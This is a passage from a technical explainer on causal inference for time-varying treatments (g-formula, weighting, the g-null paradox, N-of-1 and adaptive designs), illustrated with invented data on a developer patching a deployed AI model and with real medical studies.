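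The developer could also ignore day two and compare the 400 blocks patched on day one with the other 400. The patched blocks averaged 12.25 violations and the others 19.25, a difference of −7. Because the day-one patch was assigned by coin flip, this is a valid estimate of a different effect, that of patching on day one and then letting the developer carry on as usual. The developer usually patched on day two if day one was unpatched, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

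Robins saw a study like this as five small trials. One compares the patch on and off on day one, and the other four compare it on day two, each among blocks with the same day-one treatment and alarm. In this example, the day-two trials have 240, 160, 80 and 320 blocks. The g-formula combines their results in the proportions that would have arisen under the treatment sequence of interest.

### When the alarm and the violations share a cause

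Adjusting for the alarm can also make a useless patch look harmful. Suppose a jailbreak is circulating in half of the blocks, but the developer has no record of it. Violations average 30 when it is circulating and 10 when it is not, with or without the patch. The patch only makes the alarm less sensitive. Without the patch, the alarm is high in 90% of blocks with the jailbreak and 30% of blocks without it. With the patch, those figures fall to 35% and 5%. The overall chance of a high alarm is still 0.6 without the patch and 0.2 with it.

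| Day-one patch | Alarm | Blocks | Of these, with a jailbreak | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | High | 240 | 180 | 25 |
| Off | Low | 160 | 20 | 12.5 |
| On | High | 80 | 70 | 27.5 |
| On | Low | 320 | 130 | 18.1 |

Whether or not the alarm goes off, patched blocks have more violations than unpatched ones. The patch makes the alarm less sensitive, so usually only a jailbreak sets it off, and many jailbreaks don't. Both alarm groups therefore contain a larger share of jailbreak blocks when the patch is on. A regression with one term for the patch and one for the alarm would estimate that the patch adds 4.5 violations per 10,000.

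The g-formula gives $25 \times 0.6 + 12.5 \times 0.4 = 20$ without the patch and $27.5 \times 0.2 + 18.125 \times 0.8 = 20$ with it, so it correctly finds no effect. It needs no record of the jailbreak, because the jailbreak influenced the developer's choices only through the alarm. If engineers had also patched after reading about the jailbreak online, sequential exchangeability would fail and the formula would give the wrong answer too.

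### Rules that respond to the alarm

The "g" stands for "generalized" treatment regimes, which include dynamic regimes as well as fixed sequences. If the day-two treatment is a function $g(l)$ of the alarm, the formula becomes

$$E[Y^{g}] = \sum_l E[Y \mid A_0=a_0, L=l, A_1=g(l)]\;P(L=l \mid A_0=a_0)$$

With one yes-or-no alarm and two patch decisions, there are eight regimes. Four fix both decisions in advance, and four make the day-two patch depend on the alarm. In the first example, patching on day one and again on day two only if the alarm is high gives $25 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8 = 13$ violations. That is four more than always patching, but this rule uses the day-two patch in only a fifth of blocks. The developer might prefer it if the patch also caused needless refusals.

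### Estimation by simulation and by repeated regression

The two-day table has only eight kinds of history. Over longer periods, the formula has one probability for the alarm on each day:

$$E[Y^{\bar a}] = \sum_{\bar l} E[Y \mid \bar L=\bar l, \bar A=\bar a]\;\prod_{t} P(l_t \mid \bar l_{t-1}, \bar a_{t-1})$$

A bar over a variable means its whole history up to that time. Ten daily patch decisions, with an alarm reading between each decision and the next, can produce 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, different histories. That is too many to observe each one often enough to take an average, so analysts fit statistical models that pool information across similar histories. This version is called the parametric g-formula.

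Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to calculate it. McGrath, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *gfoRmula*, describe software that does this in two stages. It first fits a model for each changing variable, given everything before it, and a model for the outcome. It then simulates histories forwards in time, replacing the treatment at each step with the one that the plan or rule requires. For always patching in the first example:

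1. Set the patch to "on" for day one.
2. Draw an alarm, which is high with probability 0.2.
3. Set the patch to "on" for day two.
4. Assign 25 violations if the alarm was high and 5 if it was low.
5. Repeat many times and average.

With 10,000 simulated blocks the average should be 9, with a standard error of about 0.08. Simulating more blocks would shrink that error, but not the uncertainty that comes from fitting the models to 800 real blocks. To measure that uncertainty, analysts often use the bootstrap, drawing new samples of blocks from the original ones and repeating the whole analysis on each. If violations had a standard deviation of 8 within each row of the first table, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of −13 would run from about −15.3 to −10.7. Both −3.1 and −5 would fall outside that interval, so chance alone could not explain their distance from −13.

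Simulation needs a model for every variable that the developer uses in deciding when to patch. A developer who watches twenty metrics needs twenty such models as well as one for violations, and an error in any of them can bias the result. Iterated conditional expectation, which Zivich and colleagues use, avoids this by working backwards with models of the outcome alone. For always patching:

1. Fit a regression for day-two violations, given the day-one patch, the alarm and the day-two patch.
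2. For each block, keep its real alarm but set both patches to "on", and predict violations. The prediction is 25 after a high alarm and 5 after a low one.
3. Fit a second regression for these predictions, given only the day-one patch.
4. Use it to predict the result with the day-one patch on, and average over all blocks.

The 400 blocks patched on day one had 80 high alarms and 320 low ones, so the second regression predicts $(80 \times 25 + 320 \times 5)/400 = 9$. Repeating the procedure with both patches off gives 22. This method doesn't require a model of how the alarm behaves, because it uses the proportions of high and low alarms actually observed. But the analyst must repeat the whole series of regressions for each plan and each day of interest, whereas a simulation gives every day's outcome in one run.

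### A medical application

Ko, Sim and colleagues (2026) used the simulation method in *Timing of urate-lowering therapy and risk of kidney failure and mortality* to study rules much like "switch the filter on when the alarm is high". Many people with chronic kidney disease have high blood levels of uric acid, and doctors disagree about when to start drugs that lower it. A high level prompts a prescription, the drug reduces the level, and the new level influences the next decision.

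The main analysis covered 27,260 patients at a hospital in Seoul. Ko and colleagues divided their records into six-month intervals and simulated 22 years under six strategies: doctors' actual practice, never treating, and treating once uric acid reached 7, 8, 9 or 10 mg/dl. The table shows how the risks under four of these strategies differed from those under actual practice, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

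| Strategy | Death | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat from 7 mg/dl | −0.76 (−0.91 to −0.59) | −1.23 (−1.44 to −0.98) |
| Treat from 8 mg/dl | −0.37 (−0.44 to −0.29) | −0.43 (−0.55 to −0.31) |
| Treat from 10 mg/dl | +0.15 (0.05 to 0.26) | +0.53 (0.24 to 0.76) |
| Never treat | +0.35 (0.21 to 0.47) | +0.82 (0.45 to 1.10) |

Earlier treatment was associated with lower risk at every step, and a second cohort of 9,727 patients showed a consistent pattern. Two large randomised trials of these drugs had found no benefit. Ko and colleagues point out that their own estimates also show no significant difference in kidney failure within five years, so the trials may have been too short. That is possible, but then the evidence of benefit comes from the years in which the models cannot be checked against any trial.

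Those models are less accurate than the narrow intervals suggest. Under actual practice, they predicted a 22-year risk of death of 23.6%, but the observed risk was 25.6%. Ko and colleagues consider this a close match, but the two-point gap is more than twice the largest effect on the risk of death in the table. Some of the error should cancel when one simulated strategy is subtracted from another, but perhaps not all of it. The estimate for the lowest threshold also depends heavily on the models, because three-quarters of treated patients had a uric acid level of at least 8 when they started. The ranking of the strategies seems more trustworthy than the exact size of the differences.

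### Inverse-probability weighting

Another method models the treatment decisions instead of the outcomes. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, weight each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, given their history. This produces what they call a pseudopopulation, in which people who got an unusual treatment for their condition count several times and the recorded confounders no longer predict treatment.

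In the first example, a block that had the patch on, then a high alarm, then the patch on again had a probability of $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ of receiving those treatments, so its weight is $1/0.375 \approx 2.67$. If the alarm was low, the probability was $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, so the weight is 8. The 60 high-alarm blocks then count as 160 blocks, and the 80 low-alarm blocks count as 640. Their weighted average is 9, and the same calculation for blocks that never had the patch gives 22.

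Weighting suits a developer who understands its own patching decisions better than its users' behaviour. If the developer sets the patching probabilities, it knows the weights exactly. The method becomes unreliable when some choices are rare. If the developer left the patch off after only 1% of high alarms, a never-patched block with a high alarm would have a weight of 200, and a handful of such blocks would determine the result. Robins and colleagues recommend "stabilized" weights, which vary less, but these do not make the estimate more precise when the analysis estimates a separate average for each treatment sequence.

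### The g-null paradox

The parametric g-formula can wrongly estimate an effect for a treatment that does nothing. In the jailbreak example, the useless patch changed both the chance of a high alarm and the average number of violations at each alarm level. These changes cancelled exactly because each average was calculated directly from the counts. They generally cannot cancel when simple models replace the counts.

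Suppose the patch is a filter with a strictness setting, where 0 is off and 1 is full strength. A standard analysis would use a logistic model for the alarm, which makes the chance of a high alarm an S-shaped curve, and a linear model for violations. With $s$ as the day-one setting, the formula becomes

$$h(s) = \theta_0 + \theta_1\,\frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 s}}{1+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 s}} + \theta_2\,s$$

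If the filter has no effect, $h(s)$ should be the same at every setting. But $h(s)$ is the sum of a straight line and a curve, which cannot cancel each other, so it is constant only if $\theta_2=0$ and either the alarm is unrelated to violations ($\theta_1=0$) or the filter does not affect the alarm ($\beta_1=0$). Neither of the last two conditions holds here.

In the jailbreak example, a line that makes the two ends agree has a slope of 4.5 and adds 11.25 violations for a high alarm. At half strength, the logistic curve gives a 0.38 chance of a high alarm, and the formula wrongly predicts that the filter prevents 0.2 violations per 10,000 conversations. The error is small, but more data does not remove it. In a large enough study, the confidence interval would exclude zero, and the analyst would conclude that a useless filter works. Statisticians call this the g-null paradox.

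The error can be much larger over longer periods. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, simulated studies of 10,000 people in which a treatment had no effect on an outcome averaging 500. They analysed each study with simple models, which summarised a person's past condition as an average, and with flexible ones, which had a separate term for each past reading. For a treatment that was either on or off, the results were:

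| Follow-up periods | Mean error, simple models | 95% intervals containing the truth | Mean error, flexible models | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 54% | 1.4 | 86% |
| 5 | 18.2 | 0% | 4.7 | 82% |
| 10 | 21.1 | 0% | −1.1 | 94% |

When the treatment's dose could vary, the mean error over ten periods was 50.4 with simple models and −13.5 with flexible ones. Even the flexible models' intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time. Every analysis used all the variables needed for sequential exchangeability, so the errors came entirely from the models' functional form.

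McGrath and colleagues also show that the same conflict can arise when the treatment does have an effect, so it remains a concern even when a developer is confident that its patch has some effect. They advise against overly simple models and suggest checking whether the answer changes under different ones. Using flexible machine-learning algorithms directly in the formula can do worse than using ordinary regressions. These algorithms work better in "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment.

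Robins developed structural nested models in response to the paradox. They describe the effect of one last dose of treatment at each point in a person's history. In *Coherent modeling of longitudinal causal effects on binary outcomes*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2017) note that these models are always correct when the treatment has no effect, because the effect of each dose is then zero. The paper adapts the models to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a conversation contains a violation.

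A developer who only wants to know whether a patch has any effect can test for one without modelling the alarm. Given sequential exchangeability, if the patch has no effect under any rule, day-two violations are unrelated to the day-one patch and, among blocks with the same day-one patch and alarm, unrelated to the day-two patch. Both conditions hold in the jailbreak example, where violations average 20 whether or not the patch was on for day one. In the first example, the day-one groups differ by 7 violations and the day-two groups differ by 5 within every combination of day-one patch and alarm, so neither condition holds.

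## How can a method built for populations be used on a single unit?

The two-day example averaged over 800 independent blocks, and the Seoul study of uric acid followed 27,260 patients. A developer with one deployed model has only a single history, in which each day depends on the one before. Doctors have a trial design for a single patient, and statisticians have worked out when the g-formula can be applied to data from such a trial.

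### N-of-1 trials

An N-of-1 trial gives one patient a treatment and its comparator in alternating periods. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues first described it in clinical medicine in 1986, in a patient with severe asthma, according to *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* summarises their design, in which the patient goes through pairs of periods, one on the drug and one on a placebo, in random order. Neither patient nor doctor knows which is which. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* gives an earlier example, in which Cushny and Peebles tried three possible sleeping drugs on inmates of an asylum in Kalamazoo, with control nights in between.

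The N-of-1 design suits a chronic, fairly stable condition and a treatment that starts and stops working quickly. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) gives vaccines as a case where it fails. If the first vaccine makes the patient immune for life, the trial can't measure the effect of the second.

An effect that continues after the treatment has changed is called carryover. Many trials deal with it by leaving a gap without treatment, called a washout period, between one drug and the next. Suppose neither drug's direct effect lasts more than five days, every treatment period and every gap lasts five days, and nothing else changes over time. Piccininni and colleagues show that the difference between the average outcomes on the two drugs is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one rather than the other for five days.

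A switchable patch seems partly suited to such a trial, because a developer can turn a filter off in seconds and the model retains nothing from it. But users who learned to rephrase their requests while the filter was on may keep doing so after it is off. The developer also can't use a washout period in the medical sense, because "no filter" is already the comparator, and would have to discard the data from the first days after each switch.

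### Repeated days in place of repeated people

In a study of many people, an analyst estimates the probability of an outcome after a given history from the share of people with that history who had the outcome. With one person, the analyst uses the share of days with that history on which the outcome occurred. This works only if the days are comparable, which requires conditional stationarity, meaning that the rule that produces outcomes from recent history stays the same over time. The outcomes may still drift. For example, violations can rise for a month because a recorded alarm level is rising, provided that the same alarm level always carries the same risk.

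Suppose a developer calls a day "bad" if its violation rate exceeds some limit. Attackers who succeed come back, so bad days tend to follow bad days. The invented probabilities of a bad day are:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| After a good day | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After a bad day | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The filter lowers the probability by 0.3 whatever happened the day before. Conditional stationarity means that these four numbers hold throughout the trial.

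If the developer switches the filter on and off on alternate days, about 52% of unfiltered days and 31% of filtered days will be bad, a difference of 21 percentage points. This difference understates the effect of leaving the filter on, because attackers from each unfiltered day carry over into the filtered day that follows, and each unfiltered day still benefits from the previous day's filter.

The g-formula corrects for this by applying the table's probabilities one day at a time. If the filter stays off after a good day, the probability of a bad day is 0.4 on day one and $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.56$ on day two, and it settles at about 0.67. If the filter stays on instead, the probability is 0.1 on day one and $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.14$ on day two, and it settles at about 0.17. The effect of always filtering therefore grows from −0.30 on day one to −0.42 on day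 two and approaches −0.50.

The developer can learn this from a single series in which the filter was never on two days in a row. The calculation assumes that yesterday's filter affects today only through whether yesterday was bad. It also needs a fairly long series. With 200 days of data, each cell of the table would be based on 31 to 69 days, and the 95% confidence interval for the long-run effect would run from about −0.71 to −0.29.

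### From Robins to model-twin randomization

Using the g-formula on one individual goes back to *Estimation of the Causal Effect of a Time-Varying Exposure* (Robins, Greenland and Hu, 1999). Most of that paper, which studies mothers' stress and their children's illnesses as its application, concerns averages over many people, but the paper also derives a g-formula for the effect on a single subject. If the probabilities of each outcome and covariate, given their direct causes, do not change over time, the analyst can estimate them from that subject's record alone.

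Daza (2018), in *Causal Analysis of Self-tracked Time Series Data Using a Counterfactual Framework*, addresses this problem for people who record their own health with phones and wearable devices. He treats each treatment and the outcome that follows it as one unit of observation, so the units are one person's periods instead of different people. He aims to estimate the average period treatment effect, which compares a person's average outcome under different treatments in a given period. This requires what he calls stable associations, meaning that an outcome depends on its predictors in the same way in every period. Daza applied the g-formula and a weighting method to six years of his own weight and exercise records.

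Daza and Schneider (2023), in *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)*, turned this into a simulation:

1. Fit a model that predicts each outcome from the current treatment, earlier treatments and outcomes, and other recorded causes.
2. Shuffle the treatments at random across the periods.
3. Use the model to predict the outcomes under the shuffled treatments, and add random noise.
4. Compare the average outcome in treated and untreated periods.
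5. Repeat until the average difference settles down.

The fitted model is the person's "twin", and it is used to simulate an N-of-1 trial that the real person never had. Daza and Schneider tried the procedure on 222 days of Daza's step counts and sleep data.

This procedure estimates the effect of treating in one period when treatment in all other periods is random. For the filter, that effect is about −0.30, because filtered and unfiltered days would follow bad days equally often. Someone deciding whether to leave the filter on permanently needs the sustained effect, which is −0.50. Daza and Schneider describe a sustained effect as the more intuitive goal for people tracking their own health, but leave it to later work.

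### The individual-specific effect

Piccininni and colleagues define an effect that does compare always treating with never treating. Let $U$ stand for everything about the individual that is already settled when the trial begins and that goes on affecting the outcomes, such as genes, past illnesses and diet. For an individual with $U=u$, the effect in period $t$ is

$$\text{U-CATE}_t(u) = E\left[Y_t^{\bar 1} \mid U=u\right] - E\left[Y_t^{\bar 0} \mid U=u\right]$$

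where $\bar 1$ means treatment in every period up to $t$ and $\bar 0$ means no treatment in any of them. CATE stands for "conditional average treatment effect".

The U-CATE is an average because $U$ does not determine every outcome. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which a thunderstorm might raise on the day it is measured. The U-CATE is the average difference across many people who had the same $u$ but experienced different weather. In practice, $U$ is so detailed that probably only one person has any given value, so they call this an individual-specific effect. It differs from the effect of the transplant on Zeus, which compares two outcomes for one man on one occasion.

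For a deployed model, $u$ would include its weights, prompt, filters and initial users. The filter's effects on successive days (−0.30, −0.42 and so on) are its U-CATEs.

### When a difference in means is enough

In Piccininni and colleagues' basic model, each outcome depends on three things:

$$Y_t = f(A_t,\, U,\, \varepsilon_t)$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is noise drawn independently from the same distribution in each period. The function $f$ can take any form but must be the same in every period. These assumptions rule out carryover, trends, effects of one outcome on the next, and any unrecorded cause that affects several outcomes but not all of them.

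Under these conditions the U-CATE is the same in every period, and the average treated outcome minus the average untreated outcome is an unbiased estimate of it. If the outcomes vary equally with and without treatment, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome, $T$ is the number of periods and $\alpha$ is the share of them with treatment. The variance is smallest when $\alpha$ is one half. A developer who keeps a patch on for 90% of the time needs 2.8 times as many periods for the same precision.

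More periods also help when a patch covers the whole service at once. In the earlier example, comparing one week before such a patch with one week after gave a standard error of at least 14 per 100,000. Alternating weeks with and without the patch for a year would reduce it to about 3, if the basic model held.

An analyst can partly check the model by testing whether outcomes change over time across periods with the same treatment. If they do, the model is wrong. If the test finds no change, that only weakly supports the model, because such a test can easily miss a real change in a short series, as Piccininni and colleagues warn.

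### When the g-formula is needed

Their relaxed model allows most of what the basic one forbids. In each period the treatment $A_t$ comes first, then a recorded covariate $L_t$, such as an alarm, and then the outcome:

$$L_t = f_L(A_t,\, Y_{t-1},\, L_{t-1},\, U,\, \gamma_t)$$
$$Y_t = f_Y(L_t,\, A_t,\, Y_{t-1},\, L_{t-1},\, A_{t-1},\, U,\, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the covariate's noise. Yesterday's treatment can now affect today's outcome directly, and older treatments can affect it through the alarm and earlier outcomes. The U-CATE may change from one period to the next, as the filter's did, and a difference in means no longer estimates it. But $f_L$, $f_Y$ and the noise distributions must stay the same, which is the conditional stationarity assumption.

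The average outcome under an imposed sequence of treatments is then

$$E\left[Y_t^{\bar a} \mid U=u\right] = \sum_{\bar y_t,\,\bar l_t} y_t \prod_{m=1}^{t} P(y_m \mid l_m, a_m, y_{m-1}, l_{m-1}, a_{m-1}, u)\; P(l_m \mid a_m, y_{m-1}, l_{m-1}, u)$$

The sum runs over every possible history of outcomes and covariates, starting from fixed initial values. This is the g-formula from the previous section with one important difference. The probabilities are the same in every period, so the analyst can pool all the days on which a given situation came up. To compare always treating with never treating, the analyst must estimate from the one series:

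- the probability of each outcome when treatment was on for two periods in a row
- the same when treatment was off for two periods in a row
- the probability of each covariate value in a treated period
- the same in an untreated period
- the probability of each outcome just after the change from the individual's initial treatment state to the other one.

The first two items restrict the schedule. If yesterday's treatment directly affects today's outcome, the individual must at some point receive the treatment two days in a row and the comparator two days in a row, which never happens under strict daily alternation. Direct effects that last longer require longer runs.

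If the outcome and the covariate are both yes-or-no variables, there are 26 probabilities to estimate. Adding a second yes-or-no covariate raises the total to 116. Few single series are long enough to estimate that many from simple counts, so analysts usually need regression models, which carry the risks that the g-null paradox illustrates.

The single-unit version also requires a stronger assumption about unrecorded causes than the population version does. The unrecorded jailbreak in the second two-day example did not bias the g-formula. In a single series, an unrecorded jailbreak that circulates for a week is a common cause of some outcomes but not others, and even the relaxed model excludes such causes. A quiet alarm is weaker evidence that the jailbreak has gone after several filtered days than after several unfiltered ones. Days with the same recent record can therefore have different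 risks under different schedules, and pooling them can bias the estimate.

Conditional stationarity is also hard to guarantee for a commercial product. OpenAI kept training GPT-5's router between announcements, and each adjustment could change how likely a given kind of traffic was to produce a violation. Even when the assumption holds during a trial, anyone who uses the result afterwards must assume that it still holds. Piccininni and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing new outcomes with the model's predictions once the trial is over and the individual stays on one treatment.

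### Two people with acne

Piccininni and colleagues applied both models to data from a trial of an acne gel containing salicylic acid. Two participants each completed four cycles of two days without the gel followed by two days with it. They photographed the same patch of skin three times a day, which gave 48 time points per participant. Five raters scored the shuffled photographs from 0 (no visible acne) to 1 (fully covered).

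In the basic model, the difference in means was 0.081 for the first participant (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.175) and −0.094 for the second (−0.148 to −0.040). The gel appeared to help the second participant, while for the first the data were compatible with no effect or with some harm. The average of the two estimates, about −0.01, describes neither person well. The test for changes over time was not significant for either participant.

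The interpretation of the difference in means depends on the assumptions. If the gel's effects might carry over for any length of time, we can still use the difference to test whether the gel had any effect, but it no longer estimates the U-CATE. If acne depends on the time of day and nothing carries over, the difference estimates the effect averaged over a day, because the schedule covered mornings, mealtimes and bedtimes equally with and without the gel.

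In a final analysis, Piccininni and colleagues used the g-formula with 500 simulation runs and allowed for temperature, time of day, and direct effects of the gel and of earlier acne on the next time point. In the paper's November 2026 version, the estimates across the 48 time points range from 0.067 to 0.115 for the first participant and from −0.103 to −0.069 for the second. Each range includes that participant's simple difference in means.

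The variation within each range may mean little. If the simulated scores were about as noisy as the real ones, 500 runs would leave a standard error of roughly 0.01 at each time point for the first participant, which is enough to produce most of the spread. The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but both used the same four cycles. If acne changes slowly, photographs from the same two-day stretch resemble each other, and each participant supplied closer to four comparisons than 48 independent measurements.

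*Personalized Oncology* (2025) applies the U-CATE to a case where the basic model is implausible. The outcome is the size of cancer lesions before and after doctors added the drug fulvestrant, and a lesion's size depends on its size at the last scan. The study also assumes carryover, trends and shared causes, and uses a g-formula rather than a simple before-and-after test. The g-formula can adjust for the causes in its model, but doctors introduced the drug only once, so anything else that changed the lesions' growth at that moment would look like an effect of the drug. The same problem arises with a patch that a developer switches on once and leaves on.

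### What randomisation adds

The acne participants followed a fixed schedule, with the untreated days always first. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Daza and Schneider write that randomisation in an N-of-1 trial eliminates confounding due to carryover and to correlation between successive outcomes. Piccininni and colleagues reply that randomisation is unnecessary once their assumptions hold. They treat the schedule as part of the individual's circumstances, so the calculation is the same whether treatments were randomised, fixed in advance or chosen in response to the recorded past. In their view, researchers who speak of confounding here are treating periods as if they were people, and are really worried about a lack of stationarity.

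The filter example supports both sides. Assigning the filter by coin toss changes the simple difference from −0.21 to −0.30, because filtered days no longer follow unfiltered days more often than they would by chance. The g-formula gives −0.50 in the long run from either schedule, as long as its model is right.

Randomisation matters more when the model is wrong. Suppose a filter does nothing, but violations are falling by 1 per 100,000 every day for reasons nobody has recorded. If the developer leaves the filter off for 14 days and on for the next 14, it will seem to prevent 14 violations per 100,000. If a coin toss decides which fortnight is filtered, the error is either −14 or +14. It averages zero over many trials, but a developer who runs only one will still be off by 14. Choosing the 14 filtered days at random reduces the typical error to about 3, and tossing a coin within each successive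 pair of days, as in Guyatt's design, reduces it to about 0.3. Randomising and switching often therefore protects against an unrecorded trend, although frequent switching leaves less time for carryover to fade.

Many statisticians who study single units treat the potential outcomes in each period as fixed numbers and base their inference on the random assignment of treatment, the only source of chance. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) traces much of this work to a 2019 paper by Bojinov and Shephard. Lin and Ding (2025), in *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments*, use regressions in the same setting to estimate a treatment's effects at different delays. This approach is attractive because the analyst doesn't have to imagine a population of people identical to the patient, which Piccininni and colleagues concede typically does not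 exist.

Piccininni and colleagues show in their appendix that the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of the individual's average effect over the trial if there is no carryover and the schedule is randomised so that every possible schedule treats the same number of periods and each period is equally likely to be treated. This result doesn't require stationarity, but it applies only to the periods in the trial. They prefer the imagined population because it lets them state when an estimate would apply to other periods, and because the meaning of randomisation-based inference is unclear when nobody randomised the schedule. A developer has reason to want both approaches, since it must first find out whether a patch worked and then decide whether to keep it.

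### Copies of a model

The imagined population is closer to something real for an AI model than for a patient, because a developer can make any number of exact copies of the weights, system prompt and filters, patch half of them and run them all at once. If each copy serves a random group of users, both halves are exposed to the same news on the same days, so much of the week-to-week variation that distorts a before-and-after comparison cancels out.

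The developer can copy the model but not its environment. In the U-CATE, $u$ describes the whole service, including its users, and the average is over everything that might have happened to that service. Copies that run during the same fortnight are all exposed to that fortnight's conditions, and the patch might work differently in another. The copies are also less separate than the people in an ordinary trial, because attackers share jailbreaks.

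## Does choosing the patch after seeing the data invalidate the analysis?

The acne participants followed a schedule that the researchers had fixed before the trial, whereas a developer usually patches in response to the latest data. Patching this way does not by itself invalidate the g-formula, provided that the developer's choices depended only on recorded information. But it can leave no data for some comparisons and make ordinary confidence intervals wrong.

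### Why the developer's choices drop out of the formula

Let $h_t$ be everything on record when the developer makes the patch decision on day $t$, and let $\pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the developer makes choice $a_t$. If the day's alarm and violations come after the decision, the probability of the whole series is

$$\prod_t \underbrace{\pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{choice}}\;\underbrace{P(l_t \mid a_t, h_t)}_{\text{alarm}}\;\underbrace{P(y_t \mid l_t, a_t, h_t)}_{\text{violations}}$$

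The g-formula gives the mean outcome under an imposed sequence of treatments by dropping the choice terms and keeping the others. As long as the developer acts only on recorded information, the alarm and violation terms don't depend on the rule for choosing treatments, so an analyst can estimate them from data collected under any rule that produced the relevant situations.

In the two-day example, the developer used the day-two patch with probability 0.75 after a high alarm and 0.25 otherwise. If the developer had tossed a coin on day two instead, the number of blocks in each row of the table would change, but the mean violations in each row and the share of high alarms after each day-one choice would stay the same. The g-formula would still give 9 violations for always patching and 22 for never patching. The raw averages for those two groups would change from 13.6 and 16.7 to 9 and 22.

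Piccininni and colleagues note that their g-formula for a single individual also covers adaptive N-of-1 trials, in which earlier recorded results influence later treatments. In *Robust Estimation of Data-Dependent Causal Effects based on Observing a Single Time-Series*, van der Laan and Malenica (2018) add that known treatment probabilities may change over time, because only the terms the analyst must estimate need to be stationary. The formula therefore still holds if a developer becomes quicker to patch over the year.

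The developer's rule still affects precision. Zhang and van der Laan (2026) explain in *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands* that the way an experimenter assigns treatments determines how much information the data contain about an effect, but does not change how the effect is defined. Under some rules, the data contain no information about some effects.

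### What a strict threshold rule leaves unobserved

Suppose the developer in the two-day example still tosses a coin on day one but uses the day-two patch exactly when the alarm is high. Half of the eight rows disappear:

| Day-one patch | Alarm | Day-two patch | Blocks | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | High | On | 240 | 25 |
| Off | Low | Off | 160 | 10 |
| On | High | On | 80 | 25 |
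| On | Low | Off | 320 | 10 |

This rule makes confounding on day two impossible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that exchangeability holds automatically under a deterministic threshold, because the treatment is constant once the alarm is known, and a constant is independent of everything. But it adds that overlap, also called positivity, fails by definition.

To calculate the result of always patching, the developer needs the mean for patched days after a low alarm. To calculate the result of never patching, the developer needs the mean for unpatched days after a high alarm. The data contain neither kind of day. A regression cannot supply the missing means, because the alarm and the day-two patch always take the same value. It can estimate only their combined effect, which is 15 extra violations. If the analyst leaves out the alarm, the regression attributes all 15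 to the patch, although the patch prevents five.

We can recover part of the answer if we also assume that the day-two patch never increases violations. Always patching then gives at most $25 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8 = 13$ violations per 10,000 conversations, and never patching gives at least $25 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 19$, so always patching prevents at least six. The true reduction is 13, but the records fit a reduction of 6 or 20 equally well.

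The same sums answer a different question with no extra assumption. They are the mean violations when the developer follows the threshold rule on day two, without and with the day-one patch:

$$E[Y^{0,g}] = 25 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 19, \qquad E[Y^{1,g}] = 25 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8 = 13$$

where $g$ means "patch on day two if the alarm is high". The day-one patch therefore prevents six violations per 10,000 when the developer goes on to follow this rule. It lowers the chance of a high alarm by 0.4, and days after a high alarm have 15 more violations even with the patch on. The figure of 13 agrees with the earlier estimate for the same rule from the full eight-row table, as it should.

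The developer can make this comparison only because of the coin toss on day one. A developer who applies a threshold every day has followed just one rule. Suppose the developer switches on the earlier filter, which lowers the probability of a bad day by 0.3, only after bad days. In the long run about 44% of days will be bad, a figure the developer can read from the log. Leaving the filter off would give 67% and leaving it on would give 17%, but those figures depend on what happens on unfiltered days after a bad day and on filtered days after a good one, and the log contains no days of either kind.

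If the alarm is a number instead of just "high" or "low", the developer can compare days just above the threshold with days just below it. This is called regression discontinuity, and *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends it to machine-learning algorithms that make deterministic decisions from many inputs. The method estimates the effect of patching only near the threshold, and it needs many observations there. In the earlier Poisson example, where violations average 50 a week and the developer patches at 60, only about two weeks a year would have 59 or 60 violations.

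### Effects that need less overlap

Always patching and never patching are extreme policies, and a developer may only want to know what would happen if it patched somewhat more readily. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, defines an effect of this kind. The analyst multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number $\delta$, so that a probability $\pi$ becomes

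$$q = \frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

In the original two-day example, doubling the odds ($\delta = 2$) raises the chance of patching from 0.50 to 0.67 on day one. On day two, it raises the chance from 0.75 to 0.86 after a high alarm and from 0.25 to 0.40 after a low one. Using these probabilities in the g-formula gives an average of 13.9 violations, compared with 15.75 under the developer's actual practice.

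The analyst can repeat this for many values of $\delta$ and draw a single curve, however many days the study lasts. By contrast, estimating a separate average for every treatment sequence soon becomes impossible as the study gets longer. Kennedy calculates that a trial with ten treatments, each assigned by coin toss, needs nearly 12,000 patients to bring the chance of missing any sequence below 1%. Bonvini, McClean and Branson (2021) also note in *Incremental causal effects* that positivity is more likely to fail as the number of time points grows.

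Incremental effects do not need positivity, because the formula leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. But this also makes them less useful to a developer with a strict threshold. If the day-two patch follows the alarm exactly, doubling the odds changes only the coin toss on day one. Violations fall from 16 to 15, and the calculation gives no information about using the day-two patch more often. Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are generally more useful for describing how outcomes vary with the amount of treatment than for recommending a policy.

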